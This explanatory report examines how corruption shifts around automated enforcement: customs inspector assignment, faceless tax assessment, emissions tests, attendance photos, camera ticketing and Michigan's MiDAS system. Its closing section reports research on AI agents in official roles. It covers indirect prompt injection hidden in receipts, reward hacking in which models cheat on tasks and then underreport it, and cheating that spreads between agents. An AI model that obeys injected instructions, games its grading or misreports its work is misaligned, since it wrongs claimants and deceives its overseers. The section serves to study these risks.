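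Chalendard and colleagues had to rule out several innocent explanations for these patterns. One was working hours, because a broker who files mostly on Mondays will meet the inspectors who work on Mondays. When they accounted for the day of the week in a second statistical model, they still linked 10.1% of declarations to excessive pairing. The results also held when they excluded the small number of declarations filed outside office hours, when fewer inspectors work and those who do may be tired.

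The researchers also checked whether inspectors were lenient because they had learned to trust a broker or were too busy to check thoroughly. Neither the number of the broker's declarations an inspector had recently handled nor his monthly workload explained the leniency. Trust also wouldn't explain why a broker's riskiest declarations were the ones that reached the broker's usual inspector.

The researchers found it harder to rule out that someone in the IT department was steering goods to honest inspectors who knew little about those goods. To test this, they compared how each inspector treated the same type of product across brokers. Inspectors still corrected undervalued prices less often for brokers they were paired with excessively, but the link between these pairings and lost tax was no longer statistically significant. The results for whole declarations held when the researchers left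 out the three inspectors with the most excessive pairings in each half-year, so a few individuals did not account for the entire pattern.

They also applied the test to imports where nobody had a reason to rig the draw. It flagged none of the declarations in tax-exempt categories, and 1% of those in a fast-track programme where inspectors did not check the goods. A fault in the method or the software would probably have produced more false alarms.

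### The cost, and why the inspectors responsible looked good

The average declaration from a flagged pair yielded $11,423 in tax. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme it would have yielded another $2,962, or 26% more, and that tax revenue across the whole port would have been 3% higher. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, gives the same port-wide figure.

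These estimates are rough because nobody knows the true value of an undervalued shipment. They rely partly on the prices that exporting countries recorded for the same goods. They also cover only this scheme, and leave out any bribes an inspector could still take from a broker whom the computer had sent him at random.

Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year, yet the port's statistics made such inspectors look like its best staff. Suppose two inspectors each handle 100 declarations, and the tax due is 30,000 on a large declaration and 3,000 on a small one. The honest inspector gets 25 large declarations and 75 small ones, and collects 975,000. The corrupt inspector arranges to get 50 of each and charges the large importers a fifth less tax than they owe. This loses 300,000 in tax, but she still collects 1,350,000, which is 38% more than the honest inspector.

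In Toamasina, half the flagged declarations should have yielded more than $20,000, compared with a quarter of the others. In a typical half-year, the inspector responsible for the greatest losses cost the state $677,000 but collected $6.5 million, well above the average of $4.8 million. Inspectors could earn bonuses for revenue, fast clearance and detecting fraud, and the corrupt scheme improved their results on the first two. Her performance looked poor only when the researchers compared similar declarations. Among those with a large potential yield, inspectors with more excessive pairings collected less.

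### When an outside company ran the draw

The director general of customs acted on an early version of the study. Customs suspended the head of IT, and either sanctioned several inspectors or strongly encouraged them to retire. On 18 November 2017 it handed the draw to GasyNet, an outside company that already helped it with risk analysis. GasyNet's own software now chose the inspectors, and excessive pairing fell almost to zero. The drop suggests that rigging had caused the pairing, but the new draw may not account for the whole drop, because customs had also acted against the head of IT and some inspectors.

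About four months later the excessive pairing returned. GasyNet's software could assign a declaration only after receiving an automatic notice of it from the customs system. Insiders at customs found a way to switch the notice off for short periods. Customs then assigned inspectors to the declarations filed in those periods, as it had before. Staff kept 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) out of GasyNet's draw this way.

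Not all 1,275 declarations were corrupt, because honest brokers also filed during the gaps. About 36% of the 1,275 went to an inspector who was handling too many of the filing broker's declarations, and brokers tended to be paired again with the inspectors they had favoured before the reform. Declarations that GasyNet did assign showed hardly any excessive pairing except during a series of strikes, when fewer inspectors were at work. The little that occurred was not linked to risky goods or lenient treatment.

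The reform seems to have made corruption rarer but more expensive to the state each time. Withheld declarations that reached a favoured inspector made up about 2.6% of the total, compared with 10.3% earlier, but each would have yielded $11,223 more without the scheme, nearly four times the earlier loss. The port was still losing an estimated 2.6% of its revenue, compared with 3% before. Tax receipts rose in the first months of the outside draw, but the increase did not last.

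GasyNet found the missing declarations by comparing its list each day with the list of goods that had cleared customs. Before the reform, the department that was rigging the inspector assignments also owned the software that made them, and no outsider had a second list. Customs eventually stopped the withholding of declarations with the help of better IT systems.

### Anonymous tax assessors in India

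India's income tax department launched faceless assessment in 2019 to prevent deals between taxpayers and officials. A taxpayer isn't supposed to learn who is examining the return. A national centre passes messages between the taxpayer and the units that assess, verify and review the case, according to Mondaq's *Faceless Reassessment After S. 147A*. But the assessor still decides how much tax is due, so his decision is worth as much to the taxpayer as before. Because he is harder to find, his identity is now worth paying for too.

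In February 2025 India's federal investigating agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), opened a case against a deputy commissioner of income tax, two tax inspectors, five chartered accountants and one other person, and searched 18 places. In a press release reproduced in TaxGuru's *CBI Files Case Against 3 Tax Officials, 5 CAs* (2025), the CBI accuses the group of secretly disclosing the names of assessing and appeal officers, and of using confidential data on pending cases to approach taxpayers for money. The CBI said its searches had produced evidence of illicit payments.

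ThePrint's *Faceless assessment ‘scam’* gives more detail from the tax department's complaint. The deputy commissioner allegedly used WhatsApp to send a middleman lists of officers, their cases and the sums at stake. The middleman passed them to accountants in different regions, who contacted the taxpayers. Taxpayers could supposedly get large refunds sooner or favourable results in their assessments.

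The alleged scheme came to light through a complaint by a man from a farming cooperative in Gujarat. In March 2023 he received a call promising a good outcome in a pending case. He turned the offer down and soon afterwards received a formal notice asking him to justify his position. He complained to the tax department, which traced the phone number to the middleman's driver. If the notice was a punishment for refusing, the case involves extortion as well as collusion, but the timing could be a coincidence.

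None of these allegations has been proved in court. In India, opening a case starts a formal investigation and isn't a finding of guilt. The CBI arrested the deputy commissioner and the alleged middleman on 25 April 2025, and a Delhi court placed them in CBI custody for three days. The officer's lawyer objected that investigators had never called his client for questioning before the arrest, and that the officer had been under suspension since November 2024, according to The Week's *Delhi court sends I-T Dept officer CA to 3-day custody*. Sharma's *Income Tax Faceless Assessment Sabotage Case* describes the last reported step, a two-day extension of that custody. There appear to be no reports of a charge sheet, trial or verdict as of December 2026.

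A leaked tax file could be worth money to a fixer even if the assessor were honest. A fixer who knows the size of a refund and the reason for its delay can convince a taxpayer that he has influence over the case, and a taxpayer who can't contact the assessor has no easy way to check. The fixer could keep the whole bribe and claim credit if the case happened to go well.

Some taxpayers never dealt with an anonymous official. Rules issued in March 2022 provided for software to allocate cases when the tax department reopens an old assessment, but local officers whom taxpayers could identify continued to send some of the notices themselves. Courts disagreed about whether this was legal. Parliament authorised the practice retrospectively in 2026, but a High Court struck down the new provision on 10 September. The Supreme Court then agreed to hear the government's challenge urgently, as Mint's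 *SC to decide fate of reassessment notices affecting taxpayers* reported. The dispute is about legal authority, not bribery, but it matters to anyone relying on anonymity to prevent bribes, because a taxpayer who can identify the officer with power to reopen an old assessment can also negotiate a bribe with him.

### Clean cars on behalf of dirty ones

Technicians in Mexico City's vehicle emissions tests manipulated the measurement itself. Cars had to pass the test twice a year at licensed centres, nearly all of them private. A computer read the exhaust gases directly, so nobody could type in a result, and the technician did not see the readings until the certificate was printed. The authorities inspected centres without warning and required them to have surveillance cameras.

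*Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2012) explains how emissions-test centres could sell passes because technicians typed in each car's details. For a bribe, a technician entered the number plate and registration details of a dirty car and then tested a clean one, known locally as an *auto madrina* or "godmother car", so the readings were real but came from another vehicle. In 2002, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven centres, and six passed it for an extra $5 to $40.

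Oliva detected the swaps from the order of the results. Two consecutive cars in the same test lane should have unrelated emissions, after adjusting for their age, engine and other characteristics. When a centre tests a clean car in place of a customer's car and also for its own certificate, it records two nearly identical sets of readings in a row. Oliva measured how closely each car's readings for four gases resembled those of the car before it. In data for 2003, 63 of the 80 centres showed evidence of cheating.

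This test can identify corrupt centres but not how many owners cheated. To estimate that, Oliva used the centres with little sign of swapping to predict how often each type of car should pass honestly, then looked for excess passes at the other centres. At least 9.6% of owners of older cars appear to have paid bribes, of about $20 each. The real share may be higher, because owners of dirty cars had a reason to avoid the honest centres. The cars tested there would then be cleaner than average, making the predicted pass rate too high. The published version, *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015), retains both figures.

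Swapping may have replaced an older method. Mechanics used to adjust a dirty engine so that it would pass, which altered the levels of other gases. In 2002 the city's environment ministry added checks for those gases, and signs of tampering became less common. The new checks could not detect a swap, because the clean car's readings were normal.

An official test cost $16, and every second retest was free, so the bribe cost only slightly more than trying again. Oliva calculated that ending the cheating and making retests more expensive would together prevent 1,443 tons of emissions. The reduction in deaths would be worth about $1.5 million, less than the extra $3.7 million car owners would pay.

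### Photographs of work in rural India

India's rural employment scheme pays villagers for manual labour on public projects. A dishonest supervisor can record attendance for people who never came and share their wages. To prevent this, the government introduced a phone app in 2021. Since 1 January 2023, supervisors have had to use it to photograph the workers on most projects twice a day, with the time and location attached, as the Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament.

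On 8 July 2025 India's rural development ministry wrote to the states that people were misusing the attendance app for MGNREGS workers in at least seven ways. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* quotes the letter. Some supervisors had uploaded unrelated pictures or photographed an existing picture. Others had used the same picture for several attendance lists, or recorded a number of workers, or a mix of men and women, that did not match the picture. Sometimes the morning and afternoon pictures did not match, or there was no afternoon picture. The app was supposed to block the next day's attendance if the afternoon picture was missing, but users could clear the block by reinstalling the app.

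A time stamp and a location establish when and where somebody used the phone, but not whether the people on the list were there. The app could not check what was in the pictures and would accept a tree or a blank wall, according to Chakradhar Buddha of the advocacy group LibTech India, writing in The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay*. The ministry's letter establishes that such abuses took place but not how much they cost.

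The ministry responded by reintroducing human checks. Village councils must now check every photograph, while officials at block, district and state level check 20%, 10% and 5%. If the three higher levels chose their samples independently and at random, a false photograph that got past the village would have a 32% chance of being examined again. A supervisor who submitted one false photograph a day for ten days would almost certainly have at least one examined. That would be a serious deterrent if the officials looked carefully, but Buddha points out that some of them must check hundreds of photographs a day and that the ministry provided no extra staff to do it.

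The letter also tied pay to the photographs, so a worker with only one gets half a day's wage and a worker with none gets nothing. Buddha argues that this punishes honest people for a poor phone signal, and reports that officials in the Nallamala forest stopped offering work because they feared having to cover wages lost to the app's faults. The rule may also enable extortion. A supervisor could once profit by listing people who hadn't worked. He can now cost a worker a day's pay by failing to upload a photograph, so he could demand money to upload one.

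### Why the bribe moves

In these systems, bribery moved from the automated step to one that people still controlled. Mexican technicians couldn't change an emissions reading, so they tested a different car. In Toamasina, insiders first rigged the random assignment of customs declarations to inspectors and later kept some declarations out of it. Officials who recorded the features of houses for Senegal's property tax could similarly have changed a valuation by entering false information, although their actual mistakes mostly appeared to come from ignorance.

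When one step is secured, bribery can move to another because the final decision is still worth as much. Suppose an inspector will accept no less than 2,000 to undervalue a shipment. If importers can choose their inspector, a bribe saves them money whenever more than 2,000 of tax is at stake. If inspectors are assigned at random, someone must also pay an insider to rig the draw. If the insider wants 2,000 too, bribery no longer saves money on a shipment with 3,000 at stake, but it still does on one with 10,000.

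A constraint on one step should eliminate small bribes first and leave the large ones, which is roughly what happened in Toamasina. It works best when different people control the remaining steps, since each of them has to be paid and any of them might reveal the scheme. The Mexican technician handled both the car and the data entry, so he needed no accomplice and could do it for $20.

Rigging can also fall because more inspectors have become willing to take bribes. Brokers in Toamasina paid to get particular inspectors because others were less willing to cooperate. If every inspector had taken bribes on the same terms, nobody would have needed to rig the random assignment of inspectors, and the statistical test would have detected no rigging despite the bribery.

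## How do payment and revenue targets distort enforcement?

The insiders in Toamasina and the technicians in Mexico City broke rules to make money. A company or agency that runs an enforcement system can often make more money without breaking rules or falsifying cases, because someone has to choose the system's settings and many choices are lawful.

### Lawful choices that raise income

The simplest way for a city to issue more tickets is to lower the threshold for a violation, as Chicago did with its speeding margin. In Longmont, Colorado, cameras ticket drivers who go at least 11 mph over the limit or enter a junction 0.4 seconds after the light turns red, according to CBS News' *Speed and red-light cameras in Colorado city of Longmont*. Longmont's fines go into the city's general fund, though its police say they didn't expand the programme for the money.

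An operator can also change how strictly it reviews cases. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Serial red-light runner with 60 traffic violations captured on Tempe traffic cams* describes how police staff in Tempe, Arizona, throw out most of the city's camera images, keeping only those that show a true violation and a driver whose face matches the licence photograph. Without the face check, they could send many more tickets, some of them to the wrong person. Strict review has drawbacks too. One driver with out-of-state plates had about 60 violations and no citation, because staff had no good address for him. The team also had a backlog of about 13,000 violations and only 60 days to deliver each citation.

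A weak case still brings in money if the driver pays without appealing or appeals and loses. Tom Santarlas, who heard appeals against school-zone speeding tickets in Hillsborough County, Florida, told WSFL (*Florida school speed zone cameras ripping drivers off says county magistrate*) that the images did not show the signs drivers had supposedly ignored, so he often had to take the sheriff's office's word. In December 2025 he dismissed nearly every case before him, and he was then moved to other work. He believes this was retaliation, but the timing alone can't establish that. The county had a lot to lose, since paid fines had grown from about $10,000 to $285,000 a week within a year.

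### Who gains from a shorter yellow light

Traffic engineers commonly use a formula like this one to work out how long a yellow light should last on a level road:

yellow time = t + v/(2a)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the car's speed and a is a comfortable rate of braking. At 30 mph (44 feet per second), with a one-second reaction and braking of 10 feet per second squared, the formula gives 3.2 seconds. In that time the car travels 141 feet, which is also the distance it needs to stop, so a driver who is too close to stop can reach the junction before the red.

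Now suppose the yellow lasts only 2.9 seconds. A driver who is 135 feet away when it appears is too close to stop comfortably, but reaches the line 0.17 seconds after the light turns red. The same driving would have been legal with the longer yellow. The driver would not be ticketed in Longmont, where the cameras have a 0.4-second allowance, but a camera with no allowance would record an offence.

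Who profits from a shorter yellow light depends on the camera company's contract. Suppose a junction produces 1,000 tickets a month at $100 each, and shortening the yellow raises that to 1,500. Every driver pays the fine, and each ticket costs the company $5 to process. The city could pay the company $30 per ticket or a flat $30,000 a month.

| Monthly income after these costs | 1,000 tickets | 1,500 tickets | Gain from the shorter yellow |
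|---|---|---|---|
| Company, paid per ticket | $25,000 | $37,500 | $12,500 |
| City, paying per ticket | $70,000 | $105,000 | $35,000 |
| Company, paid a flat fee | $25,000 | $22,500 | −$2,500 |
| City, paying a flat fee | $70,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |

The flat fee weakens the company's reason to want a shorter yellow light but strengthens the city's. If the city also controls the traffic lights, that may be the worse arrangement. The company still has a reason to care about the number of tickets, because below 300 a month the junction would cost the city more than it brought in, and the city might not renew the contract.

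A difference of a tenth of a second led to 77,000 extra red-light tickets in Chicago. A car going 30 mph travels 4.4 feet in that time. Few drivers are in that 4.4-foot strip when a given light changes, but in a city with hundreds of cameras, the monitored lights change thousands of times a day.

A sudden rise in tickets is a reason to look for a changed setting, but it can have other causes. *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds* (Rossi, 2026), published by the Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that the city's speeding tickets rose nearly 26% after it added 50 cameras. The new cameras are an obvious explanation for that rise, whereas the much larger jump in 2021 came in the year the city lowered its speeding margin. *Speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that the institute counted $64.2 million in speed-camera revenue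 for 2025, but this was less than the city had projected. A city that has budgeted for the missing money has a reason to change another setting to issue more tickets.

### Redflex and the price of a contract

Redflex Traffic Systems won Chicago's first red-light camera contract in 2003. John Bills, the city's assistant transportation commissioner, had a vote on the committee that recommended the company. Until 2011 he used his influence to expand its business, and Redflex gave him cash, hotel stays and golf trips. Redflex hired his friend Martin O'Malley as a contractor and paid him bonuses as the city added cameras, and O'Malley passed hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bills. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*. Burton's *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to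 City of Chicago* reports that Bills received $2,000 for each of 384 cameras, or $768,000 in all.

A jury convicted Bills on all counts in January 2016. O'Malley got six months in prison, and Redflex's former chief executive, Karen Finley, got 30 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*. In February 2017 Redflex agreed to pay the city $20 million.

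Finley received another 14 months for a scheme in Ohio, and the lobbyist John Raphael received 15. Her company paid Raphael's false consulting invoices, and he passed the money to the campaigns of elected officials in Columbus and Cincinnati. In return, the company expected help winning or keeping city contracts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO Sentenced for Bribery and Fraud Scheme*.

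The bribes bought contracts, and none of these convictions was for falsifying a ticket or shortening a light. Drivers caught running red lights by Redflex cameras had still run them. Chicago's yellow-light change came three years after Bills retired, so his bribes probably didn't cause it. But paying him for each camera could still have distorted enforcement, because it rewarded him for adding cameras even at junctions that weren't dangerous.

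### SafeSpeed and the price of an approval

SafeSpeed ran red-light cameras in nearly two dozen Chicago suburbs. Federal investigators found bribes connected with its contracts and state law. In one suburb, a mayor sold influence over the penalties.

Louis Presta, the mayor of Crestwood, told a person with a financial interest in the camera company that, in exchange for cash, he would keep the share of recorded violations he approved high or raise it. In February 2018 he reported by phone that the previous week's approval rate had gone up, adding, "you got a new sheriff in town." He took $5,000 the next month. He was later sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Crestwood Mayor Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. His plea doesn't establish that any particular driver was innocent, because a reviewer can raise the approval rate substantially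 by resolving every doubtful case against the driver.

Dennis Colucci, a sales agent for SafeSpeed, earned a 14% commission on the company's revenue in Oakbrook Terrace. To protect the contract, he agreed to pay the mayor, Tony Ragucci, $3,500 a month for his continued support. Colucci's commission covered the bribe once SafeSpeed's monthly revenue in the town reached $25,000. After Colucci died in 2018, his stepsons, James and Joseph, kept up the payments until FBI raids in September 2019. Ragucci, who pleaded guilty, took about $88,000 in all, Meisner reports in *Brothers plead guilty to paying off Illinois mayor in red-light camera scheme*.

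The brothers pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2026, in what may be the investigation's last convictions. They will likely face 30 to 37 months in prison, according to the Daily Herald's *Brothers admit to scheme costing thousands*. SafeSpeed, now called AllTech Tracking, says it knew nothing of the bribes and provided no money for them. Prosecutors have not accused the company or its chief executive of wrongdoing, and they dismissed the bribery charges against its co-founder, Omar Maani, who had made secret recordings for the FBI.

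Other bribes were meant to influence legislation. State senator Martin Sandoval admitted taking $70,000 to be the company's "protector" and block a ban on red-light cameras, according to Techdirt's *SafeSpeed Executive Charged With Bribing Cook County Officials* (2020). He died before sentencing. Prosecutors said a second senator, Emil Jones III, had held back a bill for a statewide study of the cameras, which Maani feared would lead to a ban, in return for a promised $5,000 and a job for a former intern. Maani never paid the $5,000 but paid the intern $1,800 for no work. The jury deadlocked in 2025. Jones then admitted making a false statement to the FBI and agreed to pay a $6,800 fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after a year, in December 2026, according to NPR Illinois' *Sen. Emil Jones III to enter deferred prosecution agreement after bribery mistrial* (2025).

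### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

An agency can have the same incentive even when no contractor earns a share of the penalties. In 2010 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around that time the state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 partly to raise revenue. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments began with a savings target.

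MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claims and treated each one as deliberate fraud, according to the Bridge Michigan opinion article *Isn’t unemployment enough of a burden without a kick from a robo-enforcer?*. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* says that a claimant who made a mistake could be accused of fraud for choosing "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations.

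Many of the discrepancies weren't real. The agency had trouble moving records from its 30-year-old mainframe, and MiDAS could not read forms that claimants faxed and staff scanned. One landscaping worker truthfully reported quitting his job, but the agency accused him of fraud. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014, and other judges identified the same kind of fault that summer. The agency kept issuing fraud findings without human review until August 2015, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation.

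The 93% in that title refers to cases with no human involvement, in which the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people. Cases with some human involvement had a lower but still significant error rate. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings, which would make about 56,000 of them false, well above its own figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused. The agency's internal investigation identified more than 44,000 false fraud findings, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, which would be roughly 73% of 60,000.

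Accused claimants had to repay the benefits in question plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a person accused of taking $10,000 owed $50,000 plus interest. The agency sent many notices to old addresses, and a finding became final if the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days. An agency that falsely accused ten people of taking $10,000 each and lost nine appeals could therefore still collect $50,000 from the tenth. Kohl reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

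In *The MIDAS Touch*, Gipson Rankin calls this "stategraft", meaning that officials unlawfully take property from people and the state keeps the proceeds, even if no official profits personally. The money doesn't show that anyone designed MiDAS to accuse innocent people, and some of its errors initially favoured claimants. In one case it kept paying a man who had failed to register for work, though the agency later accused him of fraud over the payments. Still, an agency that loses money through an error has a strong reason to find it quickly, whereas Michigan's agency gained money and took more than a year to act on the judges' findings.

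The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people qualified, for an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Most of those wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement, because a 2019 court ruling limited the case to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The state had separately refunded money to others. It also cut the penalty from 400% to 100%.

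### The case for cameras that pay for themselves

Speed cameras can save lives even when they make money. The US road safety regulator says studies have found that they reduce deaths and injuries by 20% to 37%. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Caution* (2024) cites this range, although the centre campaigns against enforcement through fines. The evidence on red-light cameras is weaker. *Caution* also cites a 2020 analysis of 37 studies that found no significant reduction in crashes, and several studies have linked the cameras to more rear-end collisions. Verra Mobility (2026), which sells cameras, says they cut the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes by 21% in large cities, and that such crashes rose by 30% where communities removed them. The company's figures leave out rear-end collisions, so they and the 2020 analysis could both be right.

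Supporters of self-funding schemes can argue that drivers who speed should pay for the cameras, and that a poor town could not otherwise afford them. A scheme that works should also bring in less money as drivers slow down. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accidents in the Chinese city they studied to drivers learning about the cameras and changing how they drive. Citations mailed for speeding past a camera outside a high school in Wheat Ridge, Colorado, fell from about 4,100 in June 2025 to 1,100 in May 2026, according to Denver7's *Wheat Ridge reports drop in speeding as camera program enters second year* (2026). At $40 each, their face value fell from about $164,000 to $44,000 a month.

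This success becomes a problem if the camera costs $60,000 a month to run, because the town must then find $16,000 elsewhere, remove a camera that works or ticket more drivers. Gwinnett County, Georgia, renewed its school-zone cameras in 2026 although citations had fallen, according to 95.5 WSB's *Gwinnett County renews school speed camera program after drop in speeding citations* (2026). The county didn't face that choice because the scheme still brought in about $3 million at no cost to it. Some of the safety benefit may not require fines. The Fines and Fees Justice Center cites studies in which roadside signs that only displayed drivers' speeds reduced speeding and collisions.

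Human officials also respond to revenue targets, as the firms' complaints in Tajikistan suggest. A police force or court that keeps the fines it imposes has a similar reason to issue or uphold doubtful tickets. Automated enforcement differs mainly in scale, because a new camera threshold applies to every passing car from the day it takes effect.

### Where cameras stand and how they decide

Revenue targets can distort where a city puts its cameras, even if each camera treats every passing car the same. Suppose a city has one speed camera to place. On a wide road with 20,000 cars a day, 2% exceed the ticketing threshold, which would produce 400 tickets a day. Near a busy crossing with 4,000 cars a day, 1% exceed it, which would produce 40. If the crossing is where cars hit people, the camera belongs there, but it would bring in ten times as much money on the wide road.

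The choice also determines who pays, because drivers who live near the wide road will get tickets while equally fast drivers near the crossing will not. The Fines and Fees Justice Center argues that American cities have often neglected the streets of Black and other minority neighbourhoods and then made those neighbourhoods prime targets for cameras. If so, tickets could fall unevenly by race even though the software applies the same threshold to everyone.

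Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago found that the number of tickets a camera issued had little relationship to its effect on safety. This suggests that a city can't justify a camera's location by the number of drivers caught there. The finding doesn't show that Chicago chose its sites for money, because a camera that makes drivers slow down will also issue few tickets. It also doesn't show whether the cameras measured speed correctly. To test the choice of sites, an auditor would need crash records from before the cameras went up, including records for dangerous roads that never got a camera.

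## Can an AI agent in an official's role be corrupted?

The mayor of Crestwood sold his influence over red-light tickets for cash. A language model can't spend cash, so nobody can bribe it that way, but it can still make the kind of decisions people pay bribes to get, ones that the facts and the law don't support. It may follow instructions hidden in a document, or give way to a claimant who keeps arguing. It may have a target that is easier to meet by deciding cases wrongly. It may also do exactly what a dishonest person trained or configured it to do.

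The risk is greatest with AI agents because they can close a case or send a demand themselves. Officials still make the decision in most tax and benefit checks, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments and simulations.

### Hidden instructions and persistent claimants

A model that checks receipts for a tax deduction may follow an instruction hidden in one of them, because it reads the receipts together with the agency's instructions and has to infer from context which sentences are instructions to follow. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Unlike a forged receipt, it can work even when every figure is true, because it changes what the model does with the facts.

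Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models. The 41 scenarios included sorting email and fixing code, and in each the attacker controlled one item the model would read. To succeed, attackers generally had to make the model take a specified harmful action without hinting at it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

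Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In enforcement, a concealed attack could make an agent recommend dropping a case without showing the reviewer any sign that the taxpayer had dictated the recommendation.

The attackers had an easier job than a taxpayer would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for one-shot attacks. But an insider could give a taxpayer much of the same information.

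Newer models have since replaced those in the competition. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, the company that hosted it, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agency might well choose a model like Nemotron, because Nvidia publishes the model's weights and the agency could run it without sending tax records to an outside company.

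These figures aren't comparable with the competition's, which counted single attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that failed 8.5% of them would have about a 74% chance of failing at least once in 15.

A claimant can also argue with the model. A model that hears appeals must be able to change a decision when a claimant brings new evidence, but it may also give in to repetition or a false claim of authority. Officials can give in too, but a claimant can send a model fifty versions of the same plea with almost no effort. The evidence here is indirect. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tests found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Developers have strong reasons to protect those safeguards, so a model's refusal to cancel a parking fine is unlikely to withstand pressure better.

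### Why one weakness affects so many cases

Suppose an agency has 100 officials, five of whom take bribes, and assigns cases at random. A cheat has a 5% chance of getting a corrupt official, and otherwise risks offering a bribe to someone who will report him. If copies of one model handle all the cases instead, a hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, because they have the same weights. If it works 60% of the time and 1,000 claimants use it, about 600 will get the wrong decision.

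Keeping the agency's model private may not prevent this. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that some families of attacks worked across different models and scenarios. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same model. If two officials each miss one bad claim in ten, independently, both will miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of a model may both miss the same one in ten. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may correlate across copies in this way, and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

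The agency has one advantage over a police force looking for roadside bribes, because the hidden instruction stays in the file. Once the agency recognises an attack, it can search all its cases for the same text and decide the affected ones again.

### Targets that reward cheating

Suppose a tax agency rates an AI agent by how many cases it closes with a written reason. The agent can investigate each case, or it can write a plausible reason without investigating, even if nobody has bribed or deceived it. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

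Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Across the 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's tracker, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios test specifically for cheating, so an agency couldn't multiply these rates by its caseload to predict wrong decisions. The rates are more useful for choosing between models.

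The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of five leading AI models, and all five cheated by going outside the task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. When researchers asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An agency that relied on an agent's own account of its work would therefore miss much of the cheating.

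Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When agents saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. But copying is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test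 in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not fully pass. The closest equivalent in enforcement is an impossible target, such as closing every case within a day when banks take a week to answer questions. If agents could read one another's case files, they might copy an invented reason that the system had accepted. In Vaid's tests, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, so a fresh start limited the damage.

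Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting.

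### Orders that a person might refuse

A dishonest manager can order wrong decisions, but if his staff are human, he has to find people willing to obey, and one of them may report him. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can delegate the task to a machine.

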